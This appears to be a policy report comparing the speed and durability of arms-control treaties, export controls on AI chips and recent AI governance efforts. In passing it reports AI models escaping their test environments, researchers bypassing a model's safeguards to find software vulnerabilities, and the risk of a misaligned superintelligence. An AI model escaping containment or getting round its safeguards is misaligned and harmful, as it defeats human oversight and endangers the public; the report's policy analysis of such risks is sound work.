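The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and no state could veto punishments. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. A UN commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but it was never carried out. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky said "I laughed all night" when the Western powers tried again in 1951, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

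The Comprehensive Test Ban got much further. The 1963 treaty committed its parties to seek a full ban, but formal negotiations on the eventual text began only in January 1994 and took 32 months, which is about average. India, whose prime minister had first suggested a ban, then refused to let the negotiating conference pass the text on. Pakistan's ambassador said that without every nuclear-capable state "the treaty is dead", according to The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests*. Australia and more than 100 other countries took the text straight to the UN General Assembly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Test Ban Pact Saved From Stillbirth*, and it opened for signature in September 1996.

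The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, in the 25 years after the treaty opened for signature, only those three non-signatories are known to have exploded a nuclear device. A treaty can evidently influence states before it enters into force, although the large powers had also lost much of their interest in testing.

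### What the fast cases share

The quick agreements tend to share several features, but each feature also appears in at least one slow agreement or is missing from at least one quick one.

Most fast arms-control agreements followed a crisis. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, note that the test ban came only months after the Cuban missile crisis. The chemical attack in Ghouta forced the deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons. But the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though it followed Hiroshima, a bigger shock than either, and the fallout accident at Bikini led to nine years of argument before the test ban. The Ottawa convention banning landmines was made quickly without any single crisis. A shock seems to speed up a deal that is nearly ready much more than one that isn't.

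Having few parties does not guarantee a fast agreement. The hotline and the Syrian framework each needed two governments, and the test ban needed three. But the INF Treaty also had two, and its talks lasted more than seven years, while 122 countries signed the landmine ban after ten months. The landmine ban was fast partly because its supporters let the objectors stay out, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The Comprehensive Test Ban instead gave each of 44 states a veto. For AI, the number of signatures would matter less than whether the agreement could work without the most reluctant developer. Landmine campaigners could accept American and Russian mines outside the treaty, but one reckless superintelligence project outside an AI agreement would defeat its purpose.

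In several fast cases, each side could check on the other without asking permission. The 1963 test ban covered only tests that instruments could detect from abroad, and SALT I relied on spy satellites. By contrast, negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention in less than three years because they left out inspections, which allowed the Soviet Union to break it in secret.

Complying was tolerable in all the fast cases. The superpowers could go on testing underground, and the chemical companies could sell substitutes. Even Assad gave up his declared stocks to avoid something worse. Governments may also expect to gain from a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty for stability and advantage as well as disarmament. But talks can be slow even when governments would give up little. By the 1980s chemical weapons had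 lost much of their military appeal for the superpowers, yet the talks on banning them took almost 13 years, partly because inspectors would have to enter private chemical plants.

Every fast case also had earlier groundwork. The Partial Test Ban followed eight years of talks, Syria's disarmament relied on an existing convention, the Montreal Protocol built on the Vienna Convention, and the landmine treaty followed a public campaign that began in 1992. Even the hotline had come up in earlier disarmament talks. Preparation isn't enough, since the Comprehensive Test Ban had even more groundwork and still failed to enter into force. But in none of these cases did governments start from nothing and constrain a major power's weapons within a year or two. This supports the argument's claim about how long governance takes if nobody prepares before the window opens, but undermines it if somebody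 does.

### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a more general explanation. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do so because the openness that proves compliance also shows an enemy where to attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they argue that a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

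They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches. The first will keep to a deal only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which is the most the other side can offer a potential cheater as a reward and then withdraw. G is what the cheater gains from having the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side of the formula is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

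In an invented example where S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 20%, cheating is worth 7, and the watcher needs at least a 62.5% chance of detecting it. If λ rises to 25%, the watcher needs about an 87% chance. A small increase in the speed of secret work therefore requires much closer monitoring, which makes it harder to govern a technology that moves as quickly as AI.

The second condition protects the state under inspection. The more inspectors learn, the better their own side would do in a war, and past a certain point that side would rather use the information than keep the agreement. If catching cheating requires more openness than that, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one.

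Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The US government took this as a sign of guilt. But Saddam had good reason to fear inspections even with the programmes suspended, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

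Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces because that would have required inspectors, which Britain refused partly to hide how weak its defences were. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers also failed in 1964, but the superpowers reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites had made the missiles easier to count.

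The INF negotiations suggest that better inspection methods can save a deal. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

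Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and politics explains some of them about as well as their theory does. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the second round partly because they had decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, a conclusion earlier leaders might not have reached. Vaynman has since given politics more weight in her 2026 book, which argues that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to arms control, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. The Biological Weapons Convention also fits the theory badly, because states signed it without a good way to detect violations. The theory is probably better at predicting which treaties will work than which ones states will sign.

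Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and distinctive. AI has parts that resemble each. A big data centre is easy to find, but an algorithm fits on a laptop, and dangerous work inside a data centre looks much the same from outside as harmless work. In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that limits are also difficult because states don't want to give up the civilian benefits.

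### The treaties that never formed

Nearly all the dates in the table come from agreements that states signed, which makes diplomacy look faster than it is. Failed attempts rarely have a date on which they failed. Adding the Baruch Plan and the interwar effort to limit armies and air forces, both of which constrained nobody, raises the median from nine and a half years to more than thirteen. It isn't hard to think of five such failures, and with five instead of two, half of all the attempts would never have constrained anyone and there would be no median to report.

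The record is also biased in the other direction, because it includes the time governments took to want an agreement as well as the time they took to write one. Many of these treaties were slow because nobody was in a hurry. The negotiators who met 318 times in Geneva without progress were not working against a deadline, and when the leaders wanted a result in 1963, they got one in ten days. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

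A list of fast cases doesn't prove what made them fast, because with so few examples almost any shared feature can look important in hindsight. The Montreal Protocol and the Ottawa landmine treaty are probably enough to rule out the claim that serious limits always take decades. They are much weaker evidence that a frightened government could get a treaty quickly when it needed one.

### Is AI harder or easier?

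Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Most of the commentators who compared the two in September 2026 thought AI would be harder to govern. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, gives several reasons. Inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. States built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies build AI and move faster than governments can regulate them. AI also hasn't caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments alarmed Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and mean little to most people. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also thinks that slowing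 AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth argues that the superpowers reached a kind of stability because they faced each other again and again. He doubts that rivals in AI can do the same, since the technology changes too fast for them to settle into a pattern. The test ban partly supports him, because Moscow and Washington needed years of failed talks to find out which parts they could agree on. But some of the talks on AI can happen before anybody builds a dangerous system, and governments that start early have time to fail a few times.

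According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the easiest AI agreement to reach would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He considers joint testing of models before release harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. Similarly, in 1963 nuclear negotiators banned the tests they could agree to ban and left out the rest. The partial ban reduced radioactive fallout in the air but let the arms race continue through underground testing. An AI agreement that covered only narrow uses could also let the race to superintelligence continue.

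The money at stake also makes a treaty on AI harder to agree. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's draft treaty, Scher (2025) compared a CFC market of around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia alone. The first figure measures sales and the second a company's worth, so they aren't directly comparable, and Scher settled on a gap of roughly thirty times. Even a much smaller gap would give far more companies and investors a reason to fight an AI treaty than had reason to fight the Montreal Protocol.

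Scher also suggests that AI could be easier to limit by treaty in one way, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a government that believed this would have a negative G. It would gain nothing by cheating, and its rivals would hardly need to inspect it. But a government that trusted its own engineers to keep such a system under control would still be tempted to cheat, and the argument for acting alone is about careless projects of this kind.

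## How quickly have export controls been made, and did they hold?

A government can try to slow a rival without waiting for a treaty by forbidding its own companies to sell the rival what it needs. The United States has done this within days, and once within hours. But most of these controls leaked, and American administrations later dropped, suspended or loosened several of them.

An export control is a national rule that requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. A country can impose one without negotiating with its rival. But the rival hasn't promised anything, and it can buy elsewhere or learn to make the thing itself. A control can work alone if only one country sells the item. Otherwise, that country needs the other sellers to adopt similar controls, and persuading them takes most of the time.

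### The supplier groups

Since the Second World War, exporting countries have created five main groups to coordinate their controls. Members agree on common control lists, and each government then writes and enforces its own licensing rules. None of the groups is based on a treaty, so parliaments don't have to ratify their agreements.

| Group | What it covers | Starting point | Group begins work or publishes rules | Months |
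|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Arms and advanced technology for communist countries | US licensing of exports to the Soviet bloc, March 1948 | January 1950 | 22 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and equipment | India's nuclear test, May 1974 | February 1978 | 45 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and their parts | US presidential directive, November 1982 | April 1987 | 53 |
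| Australia Group | Ingredients for chemical weapons | UN finding that chemical weapons were used against Iran, March 1984 | June 1985 | 15 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and technology with military uses | End of CoCom, March 1994 | November 1996 | 31 |

The export controls took a median of 31 months to make, compared with nine and a half years for the arms-control agreements. The starting dates are judgement calls, but the median is fairly robust to them. For example, counting from the nuclear group's first formal meeting, in April 1975, shortens its time to 34 months but does not change the median.

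CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, lasted 44 years and had 17 members at the end. Soviet engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers, which IBM had announced in 1964, and started producing the copies in the early 1970s. It's hard to say how much of that delay CoCom caused, since Soviet planning also held back the country's electronics industry. Members stopped following controls that hurt their trade. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter list that CoCom kept for China, and others soon did the same. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union machines for milling quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from a Norwegian firm. The sale became public only in 1987.

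The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed because India had made its bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. A smaller committee had been drafting a list of sensitive nuclear exports since 1971 and published it within four months of India's test. The Suppliers Group took much longer, partly because its founders wanted France, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to take part.

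The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines could stop the sale of a whole plant to Pakistan, but not the sale of parts. France cancelled the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium in 1978, which closed the plutonium route to a bomb for years. But the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Pakistan bought the parts separately from European firms. The group did not agree on controls for such dual-use parts until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme.

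The other groups had similar trouble. The missile regime helped end Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, but North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles across the Middle East. The Australia Group made chemical ingredients harder to buy, but the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat kept supplying Iraq with an ingredient for mustard gas until 1988, the year Iraq killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in Halabja.

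When CoCom closed, its former members kept applying the old lists nationally, so controls did not lapse completely in the 31 months before Wassenaar. The new arrangement was weaker because members could no longer veto each other's sales. Its members also include Russia, and its lists change only by consensus. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian objections held up most updates, and the United States and its allies began adopting new controls on chip technology outside the group.

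### The first American chip rules

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter to stop selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, issued general rules on 7 October. The limits on chipmaking equipment applied that same day and the limits on AI chips two weeks later, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies had 60 days to comment, so both sets of limits took effect before the comment period ended.

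The United States needed little help from abroad to limit chip exports, because Nvidia and its main competitor AMD are American and Washington claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Chipmaking machines were harder to control because the Netherlands and Japan also sell advanced ones. BIS said it had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but those two countries had not yet agreed to match the rules. They reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, more than nine months after the American rules, and the Dutch controls on 1 September, almost eleven months after them. In the third quarter of 2023 China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales, although many of those machines were older models that the rules still allowed.

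Nvidia also adapted, soon offering Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800. These chips stayed under the American limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly, but kept nearly all the computing power of the restricted chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap from 17 November 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20.

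BIS kept patching the controls for years. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need to work quickly, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for the factories that make and package chips for other companies. By then, TSMC had made many AI chips for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, through an intermediary that hid the real customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number of processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) at more than two million.

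The next table counts how long each of the main gaps stayed open after October 2022.

| Gap in the October 2022 rules | Date of the rule that closed it | Months open |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines | September 2023 | 11 |
| Nvidia's adapted chips, A800 and H800 | November 2023 | 13 |
| Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in most other countries | November 2023 | 13 |
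| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | 26 |
| Chip factories working for disguised customers | January 2025 | 27 |
| Renting chips in overseas data centres | November 2026 | 49 |

These are the dates when the rules closed the gaps, but smuggling continued afterwards. Even without counting smuggling, every gap stayed open longer than the three to eight months by which most measurements put Chinese models behind American ones.

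### The rule that never applied

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to almost the whole world. The rule exempted 18 allies and partners from most of the chip limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that it also included the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called bad for innovation and for relations with countries in the rule's second tier. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion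 Rule* (2025) promised a replacement "in the future".

The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, it was unclear for about a year whether the 2023 restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were still in force. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

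The government also changed its mind about particular chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Trump agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose rated performance is more than six times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that the sales won't leave American customers short of chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

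China has also forced the United States to suspend a control. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. Beijing responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers everywhere need, and both sides then shelved their measures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The American rule had lasted 41 days when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November, and BIS extended the suspension in 2026.

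### Chips in other countries' data centres

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The 2023 rules barred the export of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. BIS now says the ban covered rentals all along, which would make years of openly sold services illegal.

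BIS filed a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

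"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100s. Each of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about the same rating as an H100, so a rented cluster of that size would need a licence. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company could probably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. That would be enough to run models, but awkward for training a large one.

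Disputes inside the government delayed the rule. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and the Treasury secretary had complained the week before about delays at the Commerce Department. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) relays a report that Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why Commerce had not acted on a classified warning in May about Megaspeed, a company several agencies suspected of smuggling chips to China. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and CNA reports that Trump postponed tougher limits before his meeting with Xi Jinping that week.

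The new rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. The government had already used its export powers on two AI models without those controls.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI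 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure the model was in "alignment" with American interests.

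The US government can evidently stop an American developer from serving foreigners within hours, but it's doubtful that this kept anything dangerous from them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A longer suspension might have hindered distillation, but it would also have cut off the developer's own customers.

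### Did the chip controls slow China down?

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no sales figures for smuggled chips. China got more chips legally. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell China more than a million H20s that year. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's rated performance, so if most of the smuggled chips were H100s, smuggling and legal sales supplied roughly the same computing power.

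The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies would also have had less reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they had plenty at home. China can't easily make up the shortfall with its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older equipment, at higher cost and with more defects.

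In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% while local rivals gained customers and state support. Nvidia had a lot of revenue at stake, but later events partly support him. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, apparently because they cared more about building up Huawei and other domestic suppliers. However, Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rules, so it was going to pursue self-sufficiency anyway.

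Both sides could be right over different periods. A ban on chips gives Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse local ones, which may be good in ten years, but a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many the factories can make in the meantime. Over a period of months, that shortage matters much more than the incentive to buy local chips.

It is unclear how much the shortage slowed Chinese AI, since Moonshot came close to the American models with far less compute. The controls probably added some months to China's lag, but neither the smuggling estimates nor the benchmark scores show how many, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them.

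### Speed, coverage and durability

The quickest controls covered the least or lasted the shortest time. The June 2026 order took hours, covered two models from one company and lasted 18 days. The October 2022 rules applied within two weeks and are still in force after many amendments, but they did not cover other countries' machines and data centres. The Diffusion Rule covered nearly everything, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. CoCom took 22 months to set up and lasted 44 years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 45 months and still exists.

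The groups lasted because several governments had a stake in them and no single election could undo them, not simply because they took a long time to set up. When one administration issues a control overnight, the next can reverse it. Companies that lose sales can press for its removal, and so can a target country with something to offer or withhold, as China did with rare earths. But rules that many governments agree on are hard to update. The nuclear suppliers took 14 years to cover dual-use parts, and in Wassenaar one hostile member can block a change.

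A government acting alone can therefore put an interim measure in place well within a window of a few months. Whether the measure delays the spread of dangerous AI for long enough depends on its gaps, which took between 11 and 49 months to close for AI chips. Much of that time was spent finding the gaps and arguing about them, which officials who started with the present rules would not have to repeat. Export controls need to start early, though, because a ban on new sales leaves a rival with all the chips it already owns.

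## How fast have governments moved on AI so far?

Export controls bind chip sellers. To limit what AI developers do, governments need laws or agreements with each other, and both have taken years. The European Union took 63 months to go from proposing a law to being able to enforce it against the developers of the most powerful models. The United States and China took 34 months to go from their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI to an agreement to set up a hotline, which probably isn't working yet. But most of that progress came within six months of one alarming model appearing.

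### The European Union's law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of language models. The proposal regulated AI systems by use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and putting strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators had to add some while negotiating the rest. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on these models, partly to protect their own start-ups, but the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

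| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk duties apply, as first planned | August 2026 and August 2027 | 63 and 75 |
| High-risk duties apply, after the delay | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 |

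The duties on general-purpose models matter most for dangerous AI. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release and became enforceable after 44 months. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or make it withdraw a model from the European market.

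Meanwhile the EU has delayed the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. The change took effect in July 2026, days before the first of these duties would have applied. It took eight months, compared with 39 months to bring the original law into force.

Even if fully enforced, the EU's AI Act would do little about the kind of careless project used to argue for unilateral action. It covers models that developers put on the European market, exempts military uses and does not limit how capable a model can be. A reckless company elsewhere could avoid it by not selling in Europe. The United States has no comparable federal law, only a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

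### Conventions and declarations

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. A committee began negotiating it in April 2022, and it opened for signature 29 months later, in September 2024. The median for the arms-control treaties was 33 months. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but China had taken no part in the talks.

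The convention was fairly quick because it demands little of its parties. They promise that their use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to apply this to private companies and don't have to apply it to national security. Five signatories must ratify the convention before it enters into force, and a year after the signing ceremony that had not happened.

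Calls for stronger controls on AI grew much louder at the United Nations in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) listed them in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway got 20 other countries to join them in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

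None of this constrains anyone, and some of it is not new. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Governments can stay at this stage for years, as they have with autonomous weapons. Diplomats began discussing them in Geneva in 2014, and in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty.

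The US government opposes a global scheme, so any early agreement on powerful AI would probably have to start between the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers.

### Three years of American and Chinese talks

| Meeting | Months since Woodside | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | 0 | To hold government talks on AI | An emergency channel |
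| Geneva, May 2024 | 6 | Nothing | Everything |
| Lima, November 2024 | 12 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | 30 | To open an official dialogue on AI | Its subjects |
| Washington, September 2026 | 34 | To set up a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | 36 | "Guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions | Definitions and a written text |

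As far as the public accounts show, none of these steps limits what a company may build, how much compute it may use or how capable its systems may become.

At Woodside, California, President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the United States and China needed a channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Whatever delay the chip export rules of October 2022 caused, they also gave Chinese officials another issue to raise in the talks.

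Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, thinks Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Americans are suspicious too. Chinese officials say China cares more about applying AI in industry than about reaching AGI, but Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this and thinks China simply fell behind. Some in Washington also fear that Beijing will use its lagging position to win concessions, as many Americans believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

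Biden and Xi still agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of nuclear command. The agreement probably required little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to let AI launch its missiles. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says they didn't seem very interested. The next agreement came 18 months later.

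### What broke the lull

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over the model had led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel, just before Trump's mid-May state visit to Beijing.

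At that summit the two leaders agreed to launch an official dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed a few days later. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from non-state actors. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had moved talks on AI into a more pragmatic framework.

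The two governments agreed to talk little more than a month after becoming alarmed, and agreed on an incident channel in under six months. In the 29 months between Woodside and Mythos, they had managed only the accord on nuclear weapons.

Mythos may be only part of the explanation. Trump was going to Beijing anyway, both leaders wanted to steady the relationship after a trade war, and leaders need something to announce at a summit. The alarm was also about hacking by outsiders, which both governments want to prevent. Agreeing to keep a cyberweapon from criminals is a much smaller step than agreeing to restrain their own laboratories.

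Progress slowed after the summit. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue under Trump would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The dialogue began on 20 September in New York, during a round of trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). That was four months after the two leaders agreed to hold it.

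China's commerce ministry says that the dialogue is part of the trade talks and that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead it (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This gives the dialogue senior people and regular meetings, but also ties it to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings so that they wouldn't spoil the AI talks, which is harder to do when the same two negotiators handle both.

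### An unfinished hotline

During Xi's visit, the US and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of their dialogue in November, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House used nearly the same words but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both sides also promised faster work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

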